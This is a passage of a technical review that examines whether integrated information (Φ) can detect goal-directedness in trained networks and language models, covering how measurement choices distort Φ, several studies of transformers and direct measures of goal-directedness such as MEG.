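These examples come from careful design, but networks with random connections can also have a high Φ. Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality*, studied this with the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Each unit points up or down, and in their networks each connection favours agreement between the two units it joins. The energy of the network is:

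H = − sum over connected pairs of J × s₁ × s₂

Here s is +1 for up and −1 for down, and J is the strength of the connection. A unit always flips if doing so lowers the energy. If flipping would raise the energy by ΔE, the unit flips with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is the temperature. For a ΔE of 2, the probability is about 14% at a temperature of 1 and about two in a billion at a temperature of 0.1.

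Popiel and colleagues generated 159 networks of five units with random connection strengths. They ran each network at 200 temperatures and calculated the Φ of IIT 3.0 for 2,000 successive states. The units line up at low temperatures and flip almost at random at high ones, with a critical temperature in between.

Fluctuations in Φ, measured as the average of Φ² minus the square of the average Φ, generally peaked at the critical temperature, but Φ itself did not. On average across the networks, Φ behaved much like magnetisation, the degree to which the units line up. It could be high well below the critical temperature, where it hardly varied, and it was both high and variable only near the transition. Strictly, a sharp transition requires a very large network. Popiel and colleagues simulated up to 250 units to check the model's behaviour, but they calculated Φ only for networks of five units.

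Kim and Lee (2019), in *Criticality as a Determinant of Integrated Information Φ in Human Brain Networks*, proposed that a large Φ depends on a brain network being near a critical point, and tested this with a stand-in for Φ in a large-scale brain model. Given Aguilera's criticisms of IIT 3.0, the height of any peak in Φ may also depend on which version of Φ is used.

None of the five-unit networks had sensors, motors or a task. Their Φ depended on how strongly the units influenced one another relative to the noise. In the Ising model, only this ratio matters, so doubling every connection strength has the same effect as halving the temperature. Similarly, if training makes a network's weights larger, Φ might change even though the network has not learned to evaluate outcomes. To check for this, researchers could add a second untrained baseline, with random weights scaled to the typical size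 of the trained ones.

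## Which choices make a measured value unreliable?

Two researchers can analyse the same trained network and report different values of Φ because they must make many choices when calculating it. Almost any of these choices can raise a score from zero to a clearly positive value or change which of two networks scores higher.

### Six measures on the same networks

The choice with the most options is the formula for integrated information. Tegmark classifies the possible measures by how they split the system, which probability distributions they compare and how they measure the difference. These options combine into 420 measures, but only a handful have the properties he considers essential.

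In *Measuring Integrated Information* (2019), Pedro Mediano, Anil Seth and Adam Barrett compared six measures on the same simulated networks. Each unit's next value was a weighted sum of the units' present values plus random noise. They cut every network into equal halves and calculated every score from the network's exact statistics rather than from a recording. The scores therefore disagreed because the measures are defined differently.

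Their smallest network was the pair of noisy signals used earlier to compare whole-minus-sum Φ with Φ_R. Its connections stay the same while the noise reaching the two signals becomes more alike. The figures in bits follow from the published formulas:

| Measure | What it counts | Uncorrelated noise | Noise correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Prediction lost by splitting the system | 0.12 | −0.65 |
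| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting it | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| Integrated synergy | Prediction available only from the parts together | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Causal density | Average one-way influence between units | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Decoder-based Φ | Accuracy lost when decoding the past as if the parts were separate | Above zero | Closer to zero |
| Geometric Φ | Distance from a system with the links between parts removed | Above zero | Unchanged |

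When noise is strongly correlated, stochastic interaction exceeds the 0.74 bits of information that the pair's present state carries about its next state, because the measure also counts agreement between the two at a single moment.

Mediano, Seth and Barrett argue that a good measure should approach zero as the noise in the two units becomes identical, since their signals then become copies of each other. Integrated synergy, causal density and decoder-based Φ do this. But a researcher who wants to know whether the units are connected might prefer geometric Φ, which ignores the shared noise, though neither standard was designed for detecting goals.

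The measures did not keep the same trends in other networks. In one eight-unit network, integrated synergy rose slightly with shared noise instead of falling. Decoder-based Φ also rose with shared noise in networks with random connections. *Measuring Integrated Information* reports that no two measures agreed consistently across all analyses.

The six measures agreed better on which networks scored highest. Mediano, Seth and Barrett used each measure to rank six eight-unit networks with different wiring but the same overall coupling strength. The fully connected network scored lowest on all six measures, and a one-way ring scored highest on four. Synergy and geometric Φ gave the same order as a much simpler statistic, how well the whole network's state predicts its next state, so they added nothing to that statistic's ranking in this test.

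The paper also reports a correlation of about −0.4 between several of these rankings and "small-world" structure, meaning tight clusters joined by shortcuts. But the rankings printed in the paper give correlations of −0.2 for synergy and geometric Φ, and about zero for decoder-based Φ. Six networks are too few for any of these figures to be good evidence of a relationship.

None of the six measures is causal Φ. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) tested whether stand-ins for causal Φ correlate with it. Researchers studying a trained network could run the same check on a small version of the network before relying on a stand-in.

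### Neurons, groups or combinations

The swapping pair scores 2 ibits when A and B are the units. Suppose a researcher records A and D instead, where D is on whenever A and B differ. Swapping A and B doesn't change whether they differ, so D stays the same. A's next state depends on both A and D, but D's depends only on D. Because A doesn't influence D, φ_s is zero, and whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 bit instead of 2. The pair is still doing the same thing, since anyone who knows A and D can work out B.

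This matters for trained networks because researchers often describe a network's activity using weighted combinations of its units. Such a combination may correspond more closely than any single unit to something the network represents. The scores for the units and for the combinations can differ as much as the scores for the two descriptions of the swapping pair.

IIT's rule for choosing units is to use whichever give the highest φ_s. Albantakis and colleagues say the candidates in a brain range from whole regions to neurons, atoms and anything smaller. A group can count as a single unit only if it is more integrated than any of its subsets.

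Whether a fine or coarse description of a system scores higher can depend on how noisy its units are. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* shows this by comparing two units that together carry out an imperfect AND with a single larger unit made from both. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) compares fine and coarse descriptions of one system and finds that the same cut removes less causal information from the fine one.

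Someone testing for goals has little reason to adopt IIT's rule of choosing the description with the highest φ_s. A plan might involve single units or a combination spread over thousands of them, and the definition of a goal does not link it to that description.

### Turning activations into states

Causal Φ needs a finite list of states, but most trained networks have continuous activations, so a researcher has to sort the activations into levels. The number of levels alone can determine the score. Suppose two units exchange continuous values at every step. With two equally common levels, whole-minus-sum Φ is 2 bits. With four levels it is 4 bits, with eight it is 6, and it keeps growing as the levels get finer.

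The measured value also depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose a unit's activation repeats the cycle 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, so that each activation fully determines the next. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit's states are off, off, on, on. Each state is followed equally often by "off" and "on", so the present state carries 0 bits of information about the next one. With a threshold of 0.8, it carries 0.12 bits.

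After thresholding at 0.5, two successive readings determine the next one, but a single reading doesn't. The thresholded unit is therefore no longer Markovian, meaning that its present state doesn't contain everything in its past that matters for its future, as the full description's did.

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, turn such difficulties into an argument against Φ as a fundamental physical quantity. They make three objections to IIT 3.0:

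- **Distance.** IIT 3.0 needs a distance between states, and there is no single correct one when units have more than two levels. If one unit changes by 3 and another by 4, three standard formulas put the distance at 7, 5 or 4.
- **Range.** IIT gives equal weight to every possible state. That is impossible if a variable has no upper or lower limit, because no probability distribution spreads evenly over an infinite range.
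- **Memory.** The formulas require the next state's probability given only the present state, and a system with memory doesn't have a unique one.

Recording only part of a system's state can leave the probability of its next state undefined. One example is a number that moves up or down by one at random at each step, where a researcher records only whether it is above a threshold. The probability that it will still be above the threshold at the next step is one half if it is one step above now, and one if it is higher. Averaging over these cases requires knowing how likely each height is, but the number can wander without limit, so its heights have no stable long-run distribution.

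These objections are weaker for artificial networks than for brains. Many artificial units have hard limits, such as −1 and 1, so equal weighting is possible. Even units without such limits have values stored in a finite number of bits. But weighting every bit pattern equally would be a strange choice, because in the common 32-bit format about half the patterns represent numbers between −1 and 1, while others represent numbers as large as 10^38. The full network is also Markovian once its input is known, though memory becomes a problem again if a researcher thresholds the units or averages them into groups.

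### The time step and the inputs

After two steps, each unit in the swapping pair is back in its original state. If a researcher saves only every second step, each unit appears to copy itself, and both φ_s and whole-minus-sum Φ drop from 2 to 0. Saving every third step brings them back to 2. A researcher who keeps only every tenth step to save disk space would also get 0, with no sign of a mistake.

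The inputs during measurement can have just as large an effect. Add a switch to the pair, so that the units swap when it is on and keep their own states when it is off:

| Switch during the recording | Whole-minus-sum Φ |
|---|---|
| Always on | 2 bits |
| Always off | 0 bits |
| On or off at random at each step, and not recorded | 1.12 bits |

An agent's sensors can act as the switch. A maze-running agent might combine information at junctions but not in corridors, so its score would depend on how much of the recording it spends in each. A fair comparison of trained and untrained networks therefore replays the same observations to both.

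### Which cut sets the score

Consider a network of four units, all started at random:

- Unit 1 turns on if exactly one of units 2 and 3 is on.
- Unit 2 turns on if exactly one of units 3 and 4 is on.
- Unit 3 turns on if exactly one of units 1 and 4 is on.
- Unit 4 copies unit 2.

The present state determines the next one completely, so the whole carries 4 bits. Whole-minus-sum Φ depends on how the researcher chooses the cut:

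| Rule for choosing the cut | Cut | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss | Any one unit from the other three | 2 bits |
| Smallest loss after normalisation | Units 1 and 3 from units 2 and 4 | 3 bits |
| Equal halves only | Units 1 and 3 from units 2 and 4 | 3 bits |
| Every unit separate | All four apart | 4 bits |

For a cut into two parts, the usual normalisation divides the loss by the uncertainty of the smaller part, since a small part can't share much information. Separating one unit loses 2 bits and the smaller part holds 1, so the ratio is 2. The best equal split loses 3 bits and the smaller part holds 2, so the ratio is 1.5. The equal split is selected because its ratio is lower, and the reported score is its loss before division, 3 bits.

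Normalisation can make a score jump after a tiny change in the weights. The change may give a different cut the lowest normalised loss, and the score then switches to the unnormalised loss for that cut. *Measuring Integrated Information* avoided this by comparing only cuts into equal halves.

Scores are also hard to compare when they come from dividing a system into different numbers of parts. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) points out that integrated information increases with the number of parts, because dividing a system further loses more information.

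### When several answers are equally correct

In IIT 3.0, some networks have many valid values of Φ. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) noted that a group of units can have several possible causes with the same score, and that Φ can depend on which one is chosen. Hanson and Walker wrote a program that follows every tied option and reports all the resulting values.

The problem occurs in a pair of units, one computing AND and the other OR, when both are off. The AND unit's cause could be its own previous state, the OR unit's previous state, or both together, and each option scores 1/6. But the options have different probability distributions, which IIT 3.0 uses in the next step. In a simplified calculation with only this one concept, choosing both units as the cause and effect gives 5/36, while choosing the AND unit alone gives 5/72.

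The full calculation has 83 valid answers for this pair, including zero. PyPhi reports one of them, 0.09. Hanson and Walker also examined ten networks from published work, including this pair. Only one network, made of two units that copy each other, had a single value. Three of the ten could have either zero or positive Φ. One of these three, a three-unit part of the yeast cell-cycle model, had 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83 bits. The published analysis gave a value of 0.09 and treated this part as integrated.

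There are several proposals for breaking the ties, but none is satisfactory:

| Rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Choose the cause or effect with the most units | Tied options can be the same size, as in three linked majority gates |
| Choose the one with the fewest units | Ties of equal size remain here too |
| Add up the tied values | Discards the probability distributions that IIT 3.0 is meant to compare |
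| Discard all the tied options | Gives the AND and OR pair a Φ of zero, although both units combine two inputs |

PyPhi uses the largest option. If several tie for largest, it uses the first in its list, and the single answer it gives doesn't show that this choice was arbitrary.

Hanson and Walker argue that ties become more common in larger systems, but their counting looks wrong, so the question remains open. They allow at most n² ways to spread n equal portions of probability over n states. For n = 10, their limit is 100, but the actual number is 92,378. They also count n! groups of units, although n units have only 2^n subsets.

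Symmetry probably causes many of the ties, so exact ties may be rare in a trained network with irregular weights, which has little symmetry. Near-ties could still make the measured value unreliable, because a rounding error might decide which option the software chooses.

### What IIT 4.0 settles

IIT 4.0 removes the need for a distance between states because its intrinsic difference measure compares the probabilities of one particular state.

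The new order of calculation also limits how much ties can affect the results. In IIT 3.0, a tie over one concept can change the result for the whole system. In IIT 4.0, φ_s doesn't depend on the smaller groups, so ties over their causes and effects can't affect it. These ties could still affect capital Φ, because relations depend on which units each cause and effect includes.

Barrett and colleagues say that memory and continuous states remain unsolved problems. The formulas fail if even one way of dividing up the units, time and states has memory, and nobody has worked out how to search through all the possible divisions. It is also uncertain whether the values would stay finite as the states were divided more finely. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the theory may have to be rebuilt to use only a system's state at one instant.

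In setting out integrated information theory, Albantakis and colleagues assume discrete steps, a finite number of states and a complete description of the system. They accept that a practical model will be neither complete nor built from the smallest units, but say it should capture the features relevant to what researchers want to explain.

That is a reasonable position for engineering, where Φ doesn't need to be a fundamental quantity. Engineers can fix the units, levels and time step in advance and use the same ones for every network they compare. The result then describes the networks under those choices, and could change under others. This doesn't answer Barrett and Mediano's objection to treating Φ as fundamental, since a fundamental quantity shouldn't depend on an engineer's choices.

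Barrett and colleagues argue that a number approximates Φ only if Φ is well defined for the system and the error has a known limit. Existing estimates of Φ from brain recordings meet neither condition.

### The program or the machine

Studies of trained networks measure the computational graph, meaning the network's units and the connections between them. IIT instead applies to physical things, which for a computer means its chips. Barrett and colleagues describe IIT as a non-computational theory, citing a 2024 paper by Findlay and colleagues, *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness*.

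The graph and the hardware can give different results for the same program. A feedforward network's graph has a causal Φ of zero, but the processor running it contains loops, such as the counter that tracks the current instruction and updates itself at every tick, so some of the hardware can have a φ_s above zero. The opposite can happen with the swapping pair. Its graph scores 2 ibits, but if a computer stores A and B in two memory cells, each cell holds its value during most ticks. On that timescale, the cells form a self-copying pair with a φ_s of zero.

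Training also affects the two calculations differently. The weights determine the graph's transition probability matrix, but in the machine they are values in memory, so loading a trained network changes the machine's state without changing its wiring. The same network would have the same graph on a laptop as in a data centre, even though the hardware is quite different.

The graph is the better choice for a test of goals, because moving a planner to another computer doesn't change which actions it selects or why. A Φ for the network's hardware would not show whether the network plans. But a researcher who measures the graph can't use IIT's claims about physical systems to interpret the score.

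### Short recordings, odd distributions and slow drift

The choice of recording length can also make statistical Φ unreliable, because the measure relies on a limited sample of activity. According to *Measuring Integrated Information*, the network's behaviour may change during a long recording, while a short one may miss states that the network would visit later.

Short recordings can also make Φ appear positive when it is zero. Suppose 64 units emit unrelated random numbers, so the true whole-minus-sum Φ is zero. Some units will appear to predict one another by chance, and the whole network has more pairs in which this can happen than its two halves do. With a fixed cut into halves, the Gaussian formulas would give an average Φ of about 1.6 bits for 1,000 time steps and about 0.15 bits for 10,000. Averaging each half into one signal nearly removes this error, though it discards much of the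 detail within each half.

Gaussian formulas can give values that are too low or too high when activations don't follow a bell curve. They miss relationships that don't appear as correlations, and a rare event can create a correlation between unconnected units. Suppose two such units produce random values with a variance of 1 for 1,000 steps, except that both jump to 50 at the same two successive steps. The correlation between one unit's present value and the other's next value is then about 0.42. Replacing values with ranks, as Pigozzi and Levin did, largely prevents this. Ranks help less with a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, because many of its values are tied.

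Slow drift is the easiest of these errors to mistake for integration. Suppose two unconnected units both follow something that changes slowly, such as the light level in a room, and each adds its own random noise. If the drift and the noise have equal variance, Φ_R is about 0.22 bits. If the noise has a tenth of the drift's variance, Φ_R rises to about 0.45 bits. Each unit's present value predicts the other's next value only because the light has hardly changed.

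Researchers can check for this directly in an artificial network. They can remove the connections between the two halves, replay the same inputs and measure again. Whatever score remains can't have come from those connections. The same check exposes several other errors:

| Condition | Direction of error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Only one version of Φ | Unknown | Compare several measures on the same data |
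| Arbitrary choice of units | Either | Repeat with groups and combinations of units |
| Activations sorted into levels | More levels often raise the score; a threshold can change it either way | Vary both, and test whether two past states predict better than one |
| A single time step | Either | Repeat with shorter and longer steps |
| Different inputs for each network | Either | Replay the same inputs to all of them |
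| A cut fixed in advance | Equal to the minimum over all cuts, or too high | Try other cuts |
| Tied options in IIT 3.0 | Either | Report every tied value |
| Graph and hardware treated as one system | Unknown | State which one the score describes |
| Short recording | Too high from chance correlations; too low if it misses states | Lengthen the recording and measure unrelated signals in the same way |
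| Activations that aren't Gaussian | Either | Use ranks and an estimate without the Gaussian assumption |
| Shared slow drift | Too high for Φ_R | Remove the connections between the halves and replay the inputs |

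## What has been measured in language models?

Researchers have found patterns of synergy in language models, and the components with the most synergy seem to matter for performance. But none of these studies compared a model pursuing a goal with one that wasn't, so the results provide little evidence that Φ detects goals. Several also measured something narrower than integrated information, or a property of the text rather than of the network.

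### One token at a time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling step picks one.

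Within one forward pass, every connection runs from a lower layer to a higher one, so the network is feedforward and its causal Φ is zero. This is true even with attention, which Chandaria and colleagues describe as a very wide feedforward computation whose parts don't constrain one another in both directions. Statistical Φ requires a state that changes over time, and Miyanishi and Mitani (2024), in *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, conclude that it can't be computed for a transformer alone.

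Loops appear only when the chosen token returns as input. For example, a miniature model might have two tokens, 0 and 1, and read only the last two it wrote. If it writes 1 when exactly one of them is 1, it might produce 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. If we treat the two text positions as units and each new token as a time step, the newer position's next value depends on both positions, and the older position copies the newer. Cutting either connection between them makes one position random, and the same calculation as for the swapping pair gives a φ_s of 2 ibits.

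That score doesn't depend on how the model works out the next token, because the transition probability matrix contains only next-token probabilities. A network that plans and a table with four stored answers would get the same score if they would continue every text in the same way. Counting the loop like this therefore makes Φ a measure of behaviour, although Φ was appealing because it might reveal things that can't be learned from behaviour.

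A researcher could include the network's internal units as well. Each loop would then run up through the layers, out as a token and back in at the bottom, and causal Φ could be above zero. But every loop would pass through the chosen token, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Software usually saves some results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The saved results affect later tokens directly, but only at the same layer or above, so they create no loops that bypass the chosen token.

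Miyanishi and Mitani count the generation loop but call the resulting Φ "superficial" for two reasons. First, the model's state is itself the next input, whereas a brain state has to be turned into speech or movement before it affects the outside world. Second, one can separate the transformer from the sampling step without disrupting either.

The hardware that runs a language model is a separate system from the model. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model computer of 117 units that exactly simulates a network of four units. That network forms a single complex, but the computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the computer simulated a different network, those complexes stayed much the same. If real chips behave similarly, measuring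 their Φ would reveal almost nothing about which language model they are running.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

The most detailed measurements come from Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They used attention heads as the units in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token through only some of its specialised sub-networks (experts), they used the experts as the units.

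The researchers gave the models 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a scene about forgiveness. Each model wrote 100 tokens in reply, and each token counted as one time step. At every step they recorded the length of each head's output vector (its L2 norm), which gave them 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

They then applied ΦID to every pair of heads and kept two of its sixteen components. Their "synergy" is the synergistic → synergistic component, called decoupling in studies of trained agents, and their "redundancy" is the redundant → redundant component. They averaged each head's values over all its pairs, ranked the heads from lowest to highest on both, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In a model with 200 heads, a head ranked 180th for synergy and 30th for redundancy scores 150, so high scores mark heads that rank much higher for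 synergy than for redundancy.

In every model, the middle layers had the highest scores and the layers near the input and output had the lowest. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core and compare it with the human brain, where synergy is also highest far from the sensory and motor areas. They then examined checkpoints of another model, Pythia-1B, to see whether training produced the core. The pattern was absent from the earliest checkpoints and emerged gradually.

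So the arrangement is learned, at least in Pythia-1B. But the ranks can't show whether training raised the amount of synergy, because they would stay the same if training halved the synergy of every pair of heads. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that trained agents had half the Φ_R of untrained ones.

The score also differs from Φ_R because it measures one component, while Φ_R adds up nine. The value of that component depends heavily on the rule for redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the study used the rule that takes the smallest link as the shared information. (Rosas worked on both papers.) This rule assigns the swapping pair 2 bits of decoupling even though each unit only copies the other, so some "synergistic" heads may simply be passing information back and forth between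 steps. Riedl and Rosas add that the scores count only synergy between pairs. The scores could therefore miss three heads that are informative only when taken together.

Recording only the length of a head's output also loses a lot of information, because it leaves out the direction. A head's output could point one way when the model is heading for the left exit of a maze and the opposite way when it is heading for the right, but if the lengths are the same, the recordings will be identical. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the length is a simplification, and that they left out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights.

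### Damaging the core and training it

Patterns in recordings can't show whether synergistic heads do anything important, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched heads off one after another, starting with the most synergistic. In all four models they tested, this moved the next-token probabilities further from the intact model's than switching heads off in random order did.

Next they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Noise in the most synergistic quarter reduced accuracy the most, noise in random heads reduced it less, and noise in the most redundant heads had the smallest effect.

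This is good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but weaker evidence that they matter because of synergy. The high-ranking heads cluster in the middle layers, while a random selection is spread over the whole model, so the difference may come from where the heads are. A fairer comparison would damage the same number of less synergistic heads in the same layers.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept the rest of the model fixed. They trained the most synergistic half, the most redundant half, or a random half, with five runs for each. They tried both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions.

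| Comparison on MATH | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic half against random half | No significant difference | g ≈ 1.4 |
| Synergistic half against redundant half | No significant difference | g ≈ 5.0 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. With five runs per group, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The second effect is far too large to be chance. But a large g can still mean a small gain in accuracy. If runs typically differ by half a percentage point, a g of 5 is a gain of 2.5 points.

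Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergy helps a model to generalise rather than memorise, and that reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. They may be right, but the two training methods also used different data, and one small model is limited evidence.

### Small networks built from text

Two other studies calculate causal Φ, or try to, by reducing a language model's activity to a few on-off units. *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* (Li, 2025) introduced the method, using answers to theory-of-mind tests. These tests measure how well someone works out what other people believe, intend or feel, for example by spotting irony or a hint.

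People wrote the answers, and human raters had already scored them. Li fed the answers and the test questions into four models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Mistral, and recorded the list of numbers that each layer produced for each token. Since these lists contain thousands of numbers, Li used principal component analysis to compress them into the four combinations that vary most. Li treated each combination as a unit that was on when its value was above its average. Four units have 16 joint states, and Li took the transitions between them from the sequence of tokens. Li then used the PyPhi software to calculate Φ under IIT 3.0 and 4.0.

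If Φ tracked understanding of other minds, better answers should have had higher Φ values. Li found no statistically significant evidence of this, although some patterns appeared in analyses that rearranged the data. The test covered many layers and four types of task, and it compared Φ with simpler descriptions of the same activity.

The null result is only weak evidence against Φ as a test of goals. The models processed what people had written, but didn't take the theory-of-mind tests or choose any answers themselves. The labels recorded how good each answer was, not anyone's goals. Li treats the four-unit network only as a hypothetical construct, which doesn't depend on the model's architecture once the model has produced its numbers.

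### Rewarding a model for its score

Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, adapted Li's method to produce a reward for training. They built a small network from the model's own output, treating each token as a state and each pair of consecutive tokens as a transition, so a 200-token response supplied 199 transitions. They scored every token, added up the scores, and combined the total with a reward for correct answers.

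They first tried Φ itself, which was practical to calculate only for three units and didn't help much. Most versions shortened the model's responses, but training on correct answers alone shortened them more, and accuracy hardly changed.

So they dropped the requirement of integration. Their main reward is intrinsic information, the sum of the cause and effect values that IIT 4.0 calculates before partitioning the system. It is high when each state nearly determines the states before and after it. Two unconnected units that each copy themselves get the same value as the swapping pair, so the reward behind the headline results doesn't measure integration.

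Akbari and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They tested the result on mathematics, on Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

| Training | Maths: tokens, accuracy | Countdown: tokens, accuracy | GPQA: tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 2,831, 89% | 1,189, 30% | 5,753, 17% |
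| Correct answers only | 2,930, 90% | 2,283, 37% | 5,172, 40% |
| Plus intrinsic information, 4 units | 2,248, 89% | 1,078, 35% | 3,988, 23% |
| Plus intrinsic information, 5 units | 2,059, 89% | 1,068, 30% | 4,846, 23% |

The largest saving, 31% on GPQA, is relative to the original model. Accuracy on GPQA with the new reward was 23%, which is 17 percentage points lower than with a reward for correct answers alone. It is also slightly worse than guessing, since each question has four options. The saving on mathematics looks more useful because accuracy stayed at 89%.

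The researchers attribute the shorter text to a better grasp of what comes before and after each token. But shorter text can also have a higher score per token with no change in how the model works. For example, a 10-token response that moves completely at random between 32 states will visit most of the states it reaches only once. Each of those states appears to have exactly one successor, so the sequence looks almost fully determined. In 1,000 tokens, the response will visit each state about 31 times, with many different successors, and the apparent order disappears.

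Their preliminary experiments, on a smaller model and school-level mathematics, fit this explanation quite well:

| Responses combined in each transition table | Change in length | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One | About −60% | 71% |
| All those to one question | More than −30% | About 80% |
| A whole training batch | +5% | About 80% |

The shortening vanished when the table covered a whole batch instead of a single response. A possible explanation is that writing less changes a single-response table a lot, while one response barely affects a table for a whole batch. This explanation is uncertain because the reward adds up scores over tokens, which by itself favours longer text. Scoring shuffled text of different lengths would show how large that effect is.

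The integrated information score doesn't describe the network. Its units are summaries of token representations, and the researchers assume that they are all connected to one another. They never set a unit to a value and observe what follows. One could apply the same procedure to a person's essay, as Li did to people's test answers.

Miyanishi and Mitani tried something similar earlier with GPT-2 Medium, training it on ordinary text prediction and whole-minus-sum Φ at the same time. Of these studies, only theirs explicitly addresses goals. They treat Φ as a stand-in for a "mesa-objective", a goal that a trained system acquires and that differs from the one its designers chose. But they put this goal into the training themselves, so the experiment can't show whether Φ would reveal a goal they didn't know about.

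The two quantities were closely correlated across training batches, perhaps only because both changed during training. Φ was negative. Whole-minus-sum Φ goes negative whenever the parts share enough information, and neighbouring stretches of text share a great deal. This overlap could explain the negative values, which Miyanishi and Mitani take as a sign of GPT-2's limited capacity.

### Performance and goals

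A component can be essential for doing a task well but have nothing to do with why the model does it. For example, an attention head that tracks carried digits helps with arithmetic whether the model's goal is to help a student or to impress an examiner, and damaging it makes the answers worse. If a component carries a goal, damaging it should, at least sometimes, leave the model competent but aim it at a different outcome.

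None of the experiments on the synergistic core tested for goal-directed processing. They measured changes in next-token probabilities and mathematics scores, and every version of the model was given the same task. To test for goals, researchers could ask one model to reach different exits of the same maze, then alter its most synergistic attention heads and check whether it goes to the wrong exit or fails to reach any exit.

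They could also measure synergy about a different outcome. The core study measured the information pairs of heads carry about their own next values. Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence should rest on synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. The intended exit could serve as that outcome, and the test would be whether it can be inferred from two heads together but not from either alone. This requires knowing the goals in advance, so it could be used to study how a model represents a known goal but not to detect unknown ones.

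An experiment by Riedl, which Riedl and Rosas summarise, suggests that synergy may be the wrong thing to look for. Groups of ten language-model agents each proposed whole numbers, trying to make the total match a hidden target. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Here the units are entire agents. One of the tests for synergy was:

Ψ = I(V_t ; V_t+1) − sum over agents k of I(X_k,t ; V_t+1)

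V is the group's error and X_k is agent k's guess, so Ψ is positive when the current error predicts the next one better than the individual guesses do in total, and on average it was. Even groups with no special instructions had strong synergy, though their members showed little coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl and Rosas read the redundancy as the agents' alignment with the shared goal, and the synergy as a division of roles. All the groups had the same goal, so this remains an interpretation. If it is right, measuring synergy alone would miss the agents' alignment with the goal.

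*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) studied people with an assigned goal, using a language model only as a measuring instrument. It analysed 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, and measured how much each person's earlier words improved predictions of what the other said next. The persuader's words provided 1.70 bits per token about the other person's, compared with 0.05 bits in the opposite direction, and 98% of the conversations showed the same imbalance. The two roles differ in more than their goals, since a persuader also chooses the topic. Still, mostly one-way influence distinguished the person with the goal, and a system in which influence runs only one way has a causal Φ of zero.

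## Do direct tests of goal-directedness do better?

Most direct tests clearly improve on Φ by connecting a system to a particular outcome. But tests of behaviour alone can't reliably separate a planner from a system with good stored responses. The best evidence comes from researchers who found a plan inside a network, changed it, and saw the network carry out the new plan.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

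MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a utility function, which gives every outcome a value. They then model how a system pursuing those values would behave at each level of competence, keeping its choices otherwise as random as possible. MEG is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's actual choices than a random guess does:

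MEG = the largest value, over all levels of competence, of the average of [ ln(probability the model gives the actual choice) − ln(1 / number of options) ]

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so the model's probability of moving towards the cheese is:

P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

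Here β is the level of competence, and at zero the mouse moves at random. Suppose the real mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is 0.69, which makes the model's probability of that move 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

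A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random performance a negative score would fix this. A harder problem is that a mouse with a single reflex, turning towards the smell of cheese, would get the top score, because MEG in this example equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move.

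When a system's goal is unknown, an algorithm can search many utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. Researchers still have to choose which outcomes those functions may refer to. If they leave out the outcome the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. If they include the system's own actions, any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score, because some utility function values exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes.

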